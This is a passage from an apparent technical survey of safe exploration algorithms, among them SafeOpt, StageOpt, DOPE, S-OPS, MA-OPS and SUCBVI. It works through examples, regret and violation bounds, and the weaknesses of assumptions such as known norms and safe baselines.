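4. It lists the possible expanders, which are the certified inputs with u(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h for some x′ outside the set. A high enough value there would certify something new.
5. It evaluates the input with the widest interval on either list.

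Suppose the learner has measured x = 1 until its confidence interval for f(1) is 0.9 to 1.1. It can then certify inputs from 0.1 to 1.9 as safe. The interval at 1.9 is still wide, and a high value there would extend the safe set, so 1.9 is an expander. If measurements then show that f(1.9) is at least 1.8, the learner can certify inputs up to 3.7.

Step 4 is necessary because optimism about reward does not expand the certified set. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a learner that always picks the certified input with the highest upper bound. They used 100 random functions on a grid of 2,500 points, with 100 starting points for each function and 100 evaluations per run. The optimistic learner sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it ignored low-reward inputs at the edge of the certified set that would have helped expand it.

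### The reachable safe set

In the example, the learner eventually finds that f(3.9) is about 0.1. If it knows f only to within 0.1, it cannot certify any input beyond 3.9. Sui and colleagues define the reachable safe set by starting from the seed inputs and repeatedly adding every x′ for which some x already in the set has f(x) − ε − L|x − x′| ≥ h, until nothing changes, where ε is the accuracy to which the learner knows f. With ε = 0.1, the reachable set runs from 0.1 to 3.9, and the best value of f on it is 2, at x = 2.

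A method that relies only on the slope limit cannot guarantee more, because a function that keeps falling after x = 4 and reaches −5 at x = 9 fits every safe observation equally well. The learner will therefore never try x = 9, where the true value is 3. A second safe starting point in the right-hand region would solve the problem.

A variant of SafeOpt certifies x′ whenever the lower bound ℓ(x′) is at least h, without using L. In principle, this variant could certify points across a gap that is narrow compared with the length scale, because accurate data on one side can be enough to predict both the dip and the recovery. Far from the data, its intervals are too wide to certify points this way.

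### The theorem and its sample bound

Sui and colleagues assume that f has a bounded norm and a known Lipschitz constant, that the noise is bounded and averages zero, and that the seed inputs are safe. With probability at least 1 − δ, every evaluated input is then safe, and the certified input with the highest lower bound is within ε of the best reachable value after t evaluations, once

t ≥ C(N + 1) · β²γₜ/ε².

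N is the number of inputs the learner could reach if it knew f exactly, and C = 8/ln(1 + 1/v). The proof divides the run into periods in which the certified set does not change. In each period, the widest interval on the two lists shrinks like β√(Cγₜ/t′) after t′ evaluations. Once its width is below ε, the set either grows or can grow no further. The set can grow at most N times, which gives the factor N + 1.

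The bound grows only linearly with the number of reachable inputs, but its constants are very large. Sui and colleagues use β² = 2B² + 300γₜ ln³(t/δ). In the example, with N = 41, ε = 0.1, v = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires at least 27 trillion evaluations, even with the smallest possible values of the information gain and the norm. The formula for β given earlier lowers this to about 800,000. SafeOpt found good inputs within 100 evaluations in the simulations, so the bound is a poor guide to how long a run must be.

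*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) bounds regret instead of the time to find a good input. Its algorithm has the same two phases as Safe-LUCB.

### StageOpt and several constraints

The reward and the safety value are often different quantities, and there may be several safety values. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) presents StageOpt, an algorithm that gives each safety function its own Gaussian process, safety threshold and Lipschitz constant. The learner certifies an input only if it passes the test for every constraint, but the test can use a different neighbour for each one. With n constraints, the sample bound uses the information gain from nt observations.

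StageOpt first evaluates only expanders, until the certified set stops growing, and then maximises reward inside that set with an ordinary optimistic rule. SafeOpt compares the widths of reward and safety intervals, which makes little sense if one is a temperature and the other a gripping force. Using separate stages avoids this comparison, and the learner need not measure reward in the first stage. However, the learner may use evaluations to expand into regions where the reward is low. In simulations with one or three safety functions, StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good inputs sooner.

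Sui and colleagues also used StageOpt to choose spinal cord stimulation patterns for a tetraplegic patient, in 564 trials over ten weeks. The algorithm selected no unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its choices were better than the physicians' best. These results come from a single patient, and the model assumes that the patient's response does not change during treatment. Sui and colleagues list changing conditions as future work.

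### When the constants are wrong

The guarantee depends on B, L and the kernel, all of which the user must choose before the first evaluation. In the example, a learner that assumes L = 0.5 would, after measuring x = 2, certify inputs up to 5.8 as safe, including the worst point of the gap. A learner that assumes L = 10 could not move even one grid step from x = 1.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, knew of no implementation of SafeOpt that had used a valid β. Because the theoretical values were so large, programmers had set β to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. To test the effect on safety, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a random function for each setting of β. The two computed settings used δ = 0.01, which allows about 100 unsafe runs per setting.

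| How β was set | Runs with an unsafe evaluation |
|---|---|
| Constant, β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Computed from the true norm | 0 |
| Computed from a norm of 2.5, which is too low | 1,338 |

A computable formula for β solves the first problem (second row). Fiedler and colleagues calculate β from the collected data, which avoids the worst-case information gain, and call the resulting algorithm Real-β-SafeOpt. The algorithm still depends on the norm (third row).

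Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody can currently derive a norm bound from realistic engineering knowledge. Existing formulas for the norm either require exact knowledge of the function or bound the norm only from below. Safe data cannot supply the bound either. In the example, the norm must be at least 3 because of the peak at x = 9, and no safe observation on the left reveals that peak. A very large B leaves the learner stuck at its starting point. Tuning B by trial and error risks violating the constraint, which applies from the first evaluation.

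The length scale raises the same difficulty. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cites reports of safety violations caused by misjudged kernel parameters and notes that it is often unclear how to choose these parameters for an unknown function.

### Proposed repairs

One approach removes the norm from the safety argument. In LoSBO, an algorithm by Fiedler and colleagues, an observation y at x certifies every x′ with

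y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible size of the noise. The true value at x is at least y − E, and f can fall by at most L|x − x′| on the way to x′, so x′ is safe with certainty. The Gaussian process only guides exploration, so the user can tune β freely. In exchange, the learner deducts the full E from every observation, however often it repeats a measurement, and there is no proof that it will find a good input. Fiedler and colleagues report that it explored well in simulations. The user still has to know L. An engineer may be able to derive a limit on how fast a system responds, which is easier to interpret than a norm, though *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization* points out that this is not trivial either.

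*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from data instead. In each round, the algorithm generates random functions that fit the observations and sets B no lower than one of the highest norms among them. With 130 functions, it can use the second-highest norm. The true norm then exceeds B with probability at most 5 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. The proof assumes that the true norm comes from the same distribution as the random ones. That is a strong assumption, because the user chooses the range of coefficients for the random functions without knowing how large the true function's coefficients are. If the true function needs larger coefficients, B may be too low.

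A third approach allows some unsafe evaluations. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues that adjusts β during the run to keep the share of unsafe evaluations below a chosen level α. A running tally rises in proportion to 1 − α after each unsafe evaluation and falls in proportion to α after each safe one, and a higher tally makes the certified set more conservative. With α = 0.05, 19 safe evaluations offset one unsafe one. The tally works like the dual variable λ in primal-dual learning and allows the same error cancellation. The method suits applications where a failure only wastes an experiment.

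Newer work has not removed the dependence on the norm. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) covers more kinds of noise but assumes a known norm. It also uses the norm to limit how fast f can change, through the inequality

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B√(2(k(x,x) − k(x,x′))).

This saves the user from choosing L separately, but underestimating B makes both the intervals too narrow and the certified steps too long. The 2026 review still describes the guarantees as depending on a known or estimated norm and a correct kernel.

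### From inputs to policies in an unknown system

SafeOpt can tune a controller with a few parameters, but a grid over the parameters of a large policy would be too large to use. ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) instead learns the dynamics of the system and uses them to predict the cost of policies it has never run. The next state is f(s,a) plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, where f now denotes the unknown dynamics. States and actions are continuous, and the learner knows the reward and cost functions. The constraint is the usual CMDP limit b on expected total cost per episode.

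The theory requires a norm bound for every coordinate of f, Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the cost, and a seed set of safe policies. The learner calculates a policy's highest expected cost under any plausible dynamics. It certifies a new policy if, for some certified policy, this cost plus a distance between the two policies is at most b. The distance is very conservative because a small difference in one action can change every later state. For example, suppose an episode has 10 steps with costs up to 1 per step, σ = 0.1, and both Lipschitz constants are 1. If two policies' actions differ by 0.001 at every step, the distance between them is about 1, while the maximum total cost is 10.

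ActSafe has two stages, like StageOpt. In the first, the learner runs the certified policy whose predicted trajectory passes through the states and actions where the model is most uncertain. In the second, it maximises reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode meets the constraint, and after enough episodes the policy is within ε of the best in a reachable set of policies. The required number of episodes is proportional to the product of H⁶β⁴/ε², the information gain and the number of expansions, and H⁶ is a million when H = 10.

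As and colleagues acknowledge that this version is hard to implement, so they also built a practical one. It accepts any policy whose highest cost under the plausible dynamics is within the limit. In ten episodes of pendulum and cart-pole control with Gaussian process models, it incurred no cost during learning, while a version that planned with the average model did.

For control from camera images, ActSafe replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, which has no norm-based guarantee. It also collected data for 200,000 steps without any safety requirement, because an untrained network cannot predict which actions are safe. After this warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraints far less than the other methods and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. The warm-up was less than 5 per cent of the data, but it replaced the safe seed policies that the theorem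 requires, so these results do not show that the system can learn safely from the start.

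## Zero violation in every episode of an unknown MDP

ActSafe can certify a policy it has not run only if the system's smoothness is known. With finitely many states and actions, visit counts can replace that knowledge, but the learner still needs a safe baseline and must still bound the cost of policies it has never run.

### Why an upper bound on each cost is not enough

In a bandit, a policy is safe if it stays within the limit when every action has its highest plausible cost. Yu and colleagues point out that this test fails in an MDP with unknown transitions, because a policy's cost also depends on the states it reaches.

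Suppose an episode has two steps and b = 0.25. At the first step, one action has cost 0 but leads to a bad state with probability 0.3. At the second step, every action has cost 1 in the bad state and 0 in any other state. If the learner knows these costs exactly but estimates the probability as 0.2 from its data, always taking the first-step action appears to have an expected cost of 0.2 per episode, although its true expected cost is 0.3.

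The remedy is to increase the action's cost by a penalty for uncertain transitions. This penalty is the bonus from OptCMDP-bonus with the sign reversed, so its transition part is H times the sum of the confidence widths. If the width is 0.1 for each of the two possible next states, the penalty is 2 · (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.4, which raises the planned cost to 0.6, above 0.3. The planner adds this penalty at every step, so a policy that is likely to pass through rarely visited states has a high planned cost even if its first action is familiar.

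### OptPess-LP

The 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues gave the first algorithm of this kind with regret of order √T. It knows a baseline with cost b − d. Before each episode, the learner does the following:

1. Raise every estimated cost by 1 + HS confidence radii.
2. Compute the baseline's planned cost with these raised costs and the observed transition frequencies. If it is b − d/2 or more, play the baseline.
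3. Otherwise, solve a linear program for the policy with the highest inflated reward among those whose planned cost is at most b, and play that policy.

The safety proof compares planned and true cost one step at a time. At each step, the raised cost exceeds the true cost by at least HS radii, because one further radius covers the error in the cost itself. Errors in the transition frequencies can lower the planned cost of the remaining steps by at most HS radii, so a policy's planned cost is never below its true cost. This holds for all policies at once, including those the learner has never run, as long as the confidence sets contain the true values.

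The learner is more cautious than it needs to be even in the two-action example, which has no transitions to learn. With d = 0.25, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it plays the baseline for about 4,000 episodes before step 3 applies. The untried risky action then has a raised cost of about 7.9, because the formula doesn't cap it at 1, so the learner can take that action only about once in 60 episodes. If the learner used the cap and the baseline's known cost, it could take the action one time in three from the start.

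### Three sources of regret

Liu and colleagues split the regret into three sums.

The first covers the episodes in which the learner plays only the baseline. In each one, the baseline's planned cost exceeds its true cost by at least d/2. Over n such episodes, these gaps add up to at most about H²√(S³An), plus a term that does not grow with n. Since nd/2 cannot exceed that total, n is at most of order H⁴S³A/min(d, d²). With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and d = 1, the bound is 400 million baseline episodes, ignoring logarithms, and each episode can lose up to H in reward.

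The second sum compares the best permitted policy with the reward that the learner plans for. Pessimism may exclude π⋆, so the learner inflates rewards, as OPB does in bandits. A mixture of π⋆ and the baseline is still a candidate, and convexity of the occupancy measures means that some ordinary policy has the same planned reward and cost. An inflation factor of

1 + HS + 4H(1 + HS)/d

makes this mixture look at least as good as π⋆ really is, so the second sum is never positive. In the environment above, the factor is 8,241. The learner credits an untried action with thousands of units of reward, although no episode can earn more than 10.

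The third sum is the gap between planned and true reward. Inflation multiplies the confidence radii by a factor of order H²S/d, and the radii add up to about H√(SAT) over the run. Together, the three sums give regret of order

H³√(S³AT)/d + H⁵S³A/min(d, d²),

up to logarithms, or √T/d + 1/min(d, d²) if only T and d matter.

### Smaller penalties: DOPE and DOPE+

In the experiments in *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy et al., 2021), the regret of OptPess-LP grew linearly with the number of episodes for a very long time. The penalties discouraged exploration so much that the learner kept returning to the baseline.

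DOPE makes two changes to OptPess-LP, the first of which is a tighter penalty. OptPess-LP uses the same radius for every possible next state, and after n visits these radii add up to S/√n, ignoring logarithms. DOPE uses widths like those of OptCMDP, which add up to at most about √(S/n). This reduces the regret by a factor of √S, to order H³S√(AT)/d.

The second change is to search over plausible transitions as well as policies, as OptCMDP does. The learner is then optimistic about the transitions and the reward, and pessimistic only about the cost. Favourable transitions could make an unsafe policy look safe, so the penalty has to cover the distance between the true transitions and any others in the confidence set. In simulations by Bura and colleagues, DOPE easily outperformed the earlier methods. They played only the baseline for an initial run of episodes and saw no violations.

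DOPE+, the algorithm of Yu and colleagues, removes another factor of √H. DOPE multiplies transition errors by H because the remaining cost could be that large. But the total cost of an episode lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most of order H². The variances contributed by the separate steps have to share that total, which leaves an average of order H per step and a typical deviation of √H. The regret becomes

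H^2.5·S√(AT)/d + H⁵S³A/d².

If d is proportional to H, the first term is within a factor of √S of the lower bound for learning without constraints. Yu and colleagues also repaired a flaw in DOPE's proof. The proof requires penalties that never rise, but a first transition to a new state can widen the confidence intervals. They therefore use a slightly larger width that depends only on the number of visits.

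DOPE+ improves on DOPE only in very long runs. The main term of its penalty is 8√H times the summed width, compared with 2H times for DOPE, so it is smaller only when H exceeds 16. The penalty also includes 10⁴H²S² times a squared logarithm, divided by the number of visits. With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, this term alone stays above 200,000 per step for the whole run, so no policy could meet the tightened limit. A practical version would need much smaller constants, which the safety proof would not cover.

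### Rewards that change arbitrarily: S-OPS

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) lets the rewards change arbitrarily from episode to episode, while the average costs and the transitions stay fixed. Regret is then measured against the best single policy in hindsight that satisfies the constraints.

Planning inside a pessimistic set is awkward here. The standard methods for arbitrary rewards adjust the policy gradually, and their guarantees cover only policies that were available throughout. The S-OPS learner therefore adjusts its policy inside an optimistic set, which always contains every permitted policy, and deals with safety afterwards. In each episode:

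1. Take the current exploratory policy, which may be unsafe.
2. Compute an upper bound w on its expected cost, using the highest plausible costs and the highest plausible chance of reaching each state, capped at H.
3. If w is above b, toss a coin that selects the baseline with probability (w − b)/(w − b + d), and follow the selected policy for the whole episode.

The mixture has an expected cost of at most b. In the first episode of the two-action example, w is 1, so the learner explores with probability 1/3 if d = 0.25 and 1/11 if d = 0.05. These are the allowed rates calculated in the first section. Unlike OptPess-LP, S-OPS gathers data on exploratory policies from the beginning.

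The learner observes rewards only where it goes. It divides each observed reward, written as a loss, by an upper bound on the chance of visiting that state and action, plus a small constant that prevents very large estimates. Exploration may happen in only a fraction d/H of episodes, so these estimates are noisier when the margin is small. Stradi and colleagues proved regret of order √T/min(d, d²). Zuo and Stradi applied the bandit calculation for mixing with a baseline and reduced this to

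H³S√(AT)/d + H⁴S³A/d

The first term matches DOPE's, although DOPE assumes rewards with fixed averages.

As with the earlier coin-toss policy, the guarantee applies to the mixture, not to the policy the toss selects. With H = 10, b = 5 and d = 1, the first toss selects the exploratory policy with probability 1/6, and that policy's expected cost may be 10, twice the limit.

### Searching for a better baseline: MA-OPS

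All these bounds depend on the margin d of the baseline that the user supplies, even if the environment has much safer policies. MA-OPS, also by Zuo and Stradi, first looks for one of them and then runs S-OPS with it. The search repeats these steps:

1. Find the policy with the largest margin under the most favourable plausible costs and transitions. This optimistic margin is at least ρ.
2. Compute the same policy's margin under the least favourable values.
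3. Stop and keep the original baseline if d is at least half the optimistic margin. Otherwise, stop and adopt the new policy if its pessimistic margin is at least half the optimistic one.
4. If neither holds, mix the policy with the original baseline by the S-OPS rule until the coin selects it once, then update the estimates.

Whichever policy the learner ends with has a known margin of at least ρ/2, and every episode of the search satisfies the constraint.

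The length of the search follows from the gap between the two margins in steps 1 and 2. While the search continues, each gap exceeds ρ/2. Over n exploratory episodes, the gaps add up to at most about H²S√(An), so n is at most of order H⁴S²A/ρ², and the gaps sum to order H⁴S²A/ρ. Each exploratory episode has to wait for an average of (w − b)/d baseline episodes when w exceeds b, and w − b is never larger than the gap. The whole search therefore takes of order H⁴S²A/(dρ) episodes. The total regret is of order

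H³S√(AT)/ρ + H⁵S³A/(dρ),

and Zuo and Stradi prove that its dependence on T, d and ρ is the best possible for a safe learner, up to logarithms.

Ignoring constants, this bound is lower than the one for S-OPS once T exceeds H⁴S⁴A/(ρ − d)², because the search then reduces the √T term by more than it adds to the rest of the bound. With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and ρ − d = 1, that threshold is 8 billion episodes.

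A larger margin may also come with less reward. The controller that plays the risky action 40 per cent of the time has d = 0.05 and earns 0.4. With T = 10,000 and the confidence radius from the first section, MA-OPS would search for about 3,000 episodes and adopt "always safe" with a known margin of 0.17. Each unit of excess in w then requires 6 baseline episodes instead of 20, but each episode loses 0.5 instead of 0.1, so the loss per unit of excess rises from 2 to 3. The search helps most when the original baseline is close to the limit and earns little reward. The regret bound does not distinguish these cases because it is computed with the maximum loss for every baseline episode.

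The table compares the five algorithms. Its last column shows when the √T term falls below HT, the most a learner can lose, for 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and d = ρ = 1. This calculation ignores constants, logarithms and terms that do not grow with T.

| Algorithm | Rewards | Term that grows with T | Dependence of the fixed term on the margins | Episodes until the √T term is informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
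| OptPess-LP | Fixed averages | H³√(S³AT)/d | 1/min(d, d²) | 400 million |
| DOPE | Fixed averages | H³S√(AT)/d | Left out of the published comparison | 20 million |
| DOPE+ | Fixed averages | H^2.5·S√(AT)/d | 1/d² | 2 million |
| S-OPS | Arbitrary | H³S√(AT)/d | 1/d | 20 million |
| MA-OPS | Arbitrary | H³S√(AT)/ρ | 1/(dρ) | 20 million |

### Learning without a baseline

Without a known safe policy, the first episode may already break the limit. Suppose the limit in the two-action example is changed to 0.4 and the learner does not know which action is safe. If it plays the second action with probability x, its expected cost is 0.25 + 0.5x in one case and 0.75 − 0.5x in the other. Staying within 0.4 requires x ≤ 0.3 in the first case and x ≥ 0.7 in the second, so no first policy is safe in both. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Bernasconi and colleagues that, even in bandits, no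 learner without further information can guarantee both safety in every round and regret that grows more slowly than T.

The learner can still limit the total violation if some policy has positive slack. CV-OPS, another algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, begins with a game between two learning procedures. One chooses policies to reduce the violation, and the other chooses the constraint that those policies violate most. Because both have regret guarantees, the learner can tell when the game has produced a policy with enough slack. The number of episodes this takes depends on T only through logarithmic factors. S-OPS then uses the policy as its baseline.

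Ignoring factors of S, A and H, the positive violation is of order 1/ρ⁴ and the regret is of order √T/min(ρ, ρ²) + 1/ρ⁴. The 1/ρ⁴ term is 256 at ρ = 0.25 and 160,000 at ρ = 0.05. A much smaller constant seems possible by the argument behind MA-OPS. If a learner without a baseline ran only the exploratory policies of the search, each policy would exceed the limit by at most the gap between its two margins, and these gaps add up to order 1/ρ. Zuo and Stradi's theorems assume a baseline, so they do not cover this case.

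In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) obtain constant violation for problems with several rewards, such as speed and energy use. The user states how much each reward matters, and the learner looks for a safe policy that no other safe policy beats on one reward without doing worse on another. The learner cannot find such policies by solving the unconstrained problem and discarding unsafe solutions, because the best safe compromise may be worse on every reward than some unsafe policy.

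If the learner knows a strictly safe policy and its costs, every policy it plays is safe with high probability, and the policy it returns scores within order 1/√T of the best. A second version explores safely before the user states any preference, then computes a policy for each preference without further interaction. If the learner knows neither a safe policy nor its costs, it finds a safe policy in an estimation phase, and the total violation stays below a constant. FlexDOME also keeps violation nearly constant without a known safe policy, but it uses a shrinking margin instead of a separate search.

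### Who certifies the baseline

None of the algorithms tests whether the baseline is safe before playing it. Stradi and colleagues argue that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. Li and colleagues suggest a rule-based driving controller as a baseline, one that avoids collisions and keeps to strict speed limits. Doing nothing is not safe, however, for an aircraft in flight or a patient who needs treatment, and a cautious rule may have an unknown expected cost.

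If the policy is safe but its cost is unknown, Liu and colleagues propose running it until its estimated slack is at least three confidence radii. The learner then takes the estimated cost plus one radius as the policy's cost. The slack certified this way is at least half the true slack.

However, the published radius is too small. It shrinks as episodes get longer, as if every step were an independent measurement of the episode's total cost, but one random event at the start could determine whether that total is 0 or H. With H = 10, d = 1, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, the published radius requires at most about 30 baseline episodes, while a radius that allows for totals between 0 and H can require about 14,000.

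This procedure also assumes that the baseline is safe, which is what a regulator or engineer would most want to check. If the baseline is unsafe, every test episode breaks the limit. Records from a system already in use can replace the test if conditions have not changed since. In the two-action example, it takes about 600 recorded episodes to show at 95 per cent confidence that the controller with an expected cost of 0.45 has a cost below 0.5.

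### When the margin is overstated

If the user claims that this controller has a margin of 0.25 when the true margin is 0.05, the effect depends on where an algorithm uses the claimed margin.

OptPess-LP stays safe but stops learning. It leaves the baseline controller only when the baseline's planned cost falls below 0.375, halfway between the claimed cost and the limit. The planned cost is never below the true cost of 0.45, so OptPess-LP plays the baseline forever and loses 0.1 per episode.

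S-OPS keeps learning but exceeds the cost limit. In the first episode it plays the baseline with probability 2/3, the value computed for a baseline cost of 0.25. If the exploratory policy costs 0.75, the mixture costs 0.55, and if it costs 1, the mixture costs 0.63. In general, the excess is at most the probability of playing the baseline times the error in the margin. That probability shrinks as the learner gathers data, and Zuo and Stradi bound its sum over episodes by order √T. An overstated margin therefore causes a total violation of at most that order, even if the baseline is slightly unsafe.

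MA-OPS can correct the error because it calculates the margin of any new baseline from data. But a claimed margin of 0.25 is large enough to end the search early, so the learner keeps the controller it should have replaced.

### What the failure probability permits

When a zero-violation guarantee fails, the learner may violate the constraints in many episodes. If early observations lead it to underestimate an action's constraint cost, it may keep choosing that action until later data correct the estimate, and no theorem here bounds the violation in the meantime.

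The failure probability δ also applies to each run separately. A company that trains 1,000 independent learners with δ = 0.05 could see up to 50 of them, on average, break the limit at some point. To keep the probability that any learner fails at or below 0.05, it would have to set δ to 0.00005 for each one. In the two-action example with T = 10,000, each learner would then need about 54 per cent more data to reach the same accuracy.

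## Constraints at every step and irreversible mistakes

Algorithms such as S-OPS keep the expected total cost of every episode within the limit, but a single step can still have a very high cost. A limit b′ on the cost of each step prevents this but makes planning harder, because an action may satisfy the limit now and lead to a state where every action exceeds it.

### A dead end in four states

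Suppose episodes have three steps, b′ = 0.5, and there are four states with two actions each. The pit has cost 1 and the other states have cost 0.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Detour | 0.5 | Road |
| Start | Short cut | 1 | Road with probability 0.9, ledge with probability 0.1 |
| Road | Either | 0 | Road |
| Ledge | Either | 0 | Pit |

Neither the start nor the ledge violates the constraint, so a learner that checks each step separately has no reason to avoid the short cut, even though it ends in the pit one time in ten. The ledge is a dead end, meaning a state that is safe in itself but from which no action reliably keeps the learner safe.

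A learner that knew the environment could find dead ends by working backwards. It marks the pit at step 3. At step 2 it also marks every state where every action might lead to a marked state, which adds the ledge. At step 1 it drops every action that might lead to a marked state, which rules out the short cut and leaves the detour. Any chance of reaching a marked state is enough, so the learner would drop the short cut even if it led to the ledge once in a million times. By contrast, a limit of 0.5 on the episode's expected cost would permit the short cut, whose expected cost is 0.1.

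### Learning where the dead ends are

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) assumes that the learner knows nothing about safety in advance and that some policy avoids every unsafe state. Costs depend only on the state. In the paper's algorithm, SUCBVI, the learner keeps a list of the next states it has seen after each action. Before each episode, it works backwards, using these lists and optimistic costs to mark states as unsafe, then plans for reward with the remaining actions. The lists start empty, so every action looks safe at first, and with high probability the learner never drops a safe action.

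In the example with T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs 109 visits to the pit before the optimistic cost rises above 0.5, if the observed average equals the true cost. That takes about 1,090 shortcuts and produces a violation of about 55. After that, the learner always takes the detour.

The general violation bound has two parts, up to logarithms:

√(SHT) + S²AH².

The first part covers unsafe states that still look safe. After n visits, such a state can exceed the limit by at most about 1/√n, which adds up to about √(SHT) over S states and HT steps. The second part covers surprises, when the learner first sees a particular next state follow a given step, state and action. There can be at most HS²A surprises, and each can cause violations in at most H steps. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, the second part is 200,000, and it exceeds the first until about 200 million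 episodes.

If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least g, the first part becomes S/g, which does not grow with T, because detecting an excess of g takes about 1/g² visits and each visit adds g to the violation. But if g is small, the run may end before the learner detects the excess. If the pit exceeded the limit by only 0.1, the learner would need 2,718 visits to detect it. A run of 10,000 episodes would end after about 1,000 visits, with a violation of 100.

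Xiong and colleagues give a regret bound of H²√(SAT) for T episodes in their abstract, but the bound in their theorem is smaller by a factor of √H. The abstract's bound is the one that follows from their algorithm's reward bonus, which is of order H/√n for each combination of step, state and action.

They also prove two lower bounds. Under the first, any learner whose expected regret stays below HT/24 in every environment must have an expected violation of at least order √(SHT) in some environment. When H = 10, the condition allows an average regret of 0.42 per episode, so in practice it excludes only learners that hardly learn. SUCBVI therefore has the best possible violation rate for long runs.

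The second lower bound shows that a constraint can make an easy problem hard, even for a learner that may sometimes violate it. In some families of environments, a learner without a constraint can achieve regret of order n^(1/4), where n = HT is the total number of steps. Any learner that keeps its expected violation to order √n, however, must have regret of order √(HSn) in at least one of those environments. For a million steps, ignoring the other factors, that is 32 compared with 1,000.

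### A safe policy for any reward

Sometimes the user decides on the reward only after exploration. Xiong and colleagues also present SRF-UCRL, which explores without any reward signal. In each episode the learner heads for the states and actions where its estimates are most uncertain, using only actions that still look safe. It stops when the uncertainty from the starting state falls below ε/2. For any reward function the user then supplies, it can compute a policy whose reward is within ε of the best safe policy and whose expected step-wise violation is at most ε. The number of episodes is at most of order

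(S²AH²/ε + H⁴SA/ε²) · (ln(1/δ) + S).

The first term in the first bracket is the extra amount required for safety. With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, it is 2 million, compared with 100 million for the second term.

The tolerance ε also weakens the meaning of "safe". In the four-state example, the short cut ends in the pit with probability 0.1 and exceeds the limit there by 0.5, so its expected violation is 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the algorithm could return the short cut and still satisfy the guarantee.

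### What makes one environment harder than another

The bounds above depend on the size of the environment, but environments of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. Zuo and colleagues measure the difficulty of a particular environment, or instance, by two quantities. Var⋆ is the largest variance of an episode's total reward under any safe policy, and 𝒞 measures how hard it is to rule out the unsafe actions that the learner can reach while behaving safely.

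𝒞 is computed backwards. A state's difficulty is the sum of its unsafe actions' contributions. An action whose cost exceeds the limit by g contributes 1/g². An action that is unsafe only because it may lead to a dead end contributes the difficulty of that dead end divided by the probability of reaching it. If it may lead to several dead ends, only the easiest one counts, because one is enough to rule out the action.

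In the example, each of the two actions in the pit contributes 1/0.5² = 4, so the pit has difficulty 8. Each action on the ledge leads to the pit with certainty, so the ledge has difficulty 16. The short cut reaches the ledge with probability 0.1, which gives 𝒞 = 160. If that probability were 0.001, 𝒞 would be 16,000, even though the short cut would be far less dangerous.

For their algorithm, SVAE, Zuo and colleagues prove regret of at most order

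√(SAH · T · Var⋆) + S√(AH³ · min(T, 𝒞)) + S²AH²,

up to logarithms. (The first term can be smaller if the learner happens to follow paths with little randomness.) The second term stops growing once T exceeds 𝒞. In the example, the detour and the road involve no randomness, so Var⋆ is 0 if the rewards have no noise, and the whole bound then grows only logarithmically.

Safety constraints can therefore make reward easier to learn, because they may remove random transitions. Suppose a safe path contains at most B random transitions, and the possible outcomes of each differ by at most w in expected future reward. Zuo and colleagues show that random transitions then contribute at most Bw²/4 to the variance of a safe policy's reward. In the example, the shortcut is the only random transition, so removing it leaves B = 0.

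The SVAE learner uses observed variance to narrow its reward estimates but not its cost estimates. An action with a rare but very high cost may show no variance until that cost first occurs.

SVAE allows costs to depend on the action and the step as well as the state, and its violation bound is H√(SAT) + S²AH². A lower bound on regret, of order √(SAH · T · Var⋆) + √(SAH · min(T, 𝒞)), shows that both Var⋆ and 𝒞 matter. Its first term matches the regret upper bound up to logarithms, but its second term is smaller than the corresponding upper-bound term by a factor of H√S. The minimum regret needed to identify the safe actions is therefore still unknown.

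### Forbidding every unsafe step

SUCBVI and SVAE learn which states are unsafe by entering them. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) instead requires that, with high probability, the learner never takes an unsafe step. Its algorithm, LSVI-NEW, uses the same backward procedure with pessimistic costs. The learner may take an action only if, for every possible next state, the highest plausible cost is within the limit and the learner has already certified that state for the next step.

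This requires much stronger assumptions:

- The learner knows which next states are possible after each action, though not their probabilities.
- It knows a safe set of states and actions that it can stay inside for a whole episode, and the costs there.
- Costs and transition probabilities are weighted sums of m known features with unknown weights, so safe steps give information about untried ones.
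- The features form a star-convex set around the known safe ones, as in linear bandits.
- Similar features give similar rewards and lead to similar later features.

The four-state example shows why the first assumption matters. A learner that did not know whether the short cut could lead to the ledge would have to either avoid the short cut forever, losing 0.5 per episode if it was safe, or try it and risk the pit.

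Pessimism about costs again requires extra optimism about rewards. Shi and colleagues add three bonuses to the usual one, for uncertainty about the safety of the current step, later steps and earlier steps. The learner needs the bonus for later steps because, even when it knows an action is safe now, it may be unable to take it until it has certified that the states that follow are safe.

Let d′ be the smallest slack of the known safe set under b′, minus an allowance for how much an action's cost can vary between its possible next states. The regret is at most of order H³√(m³T)/d′, and Shi and colleagues prove a lower bound for safe learners of

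max{mH√T/(16√2), H/(24d′²)}.

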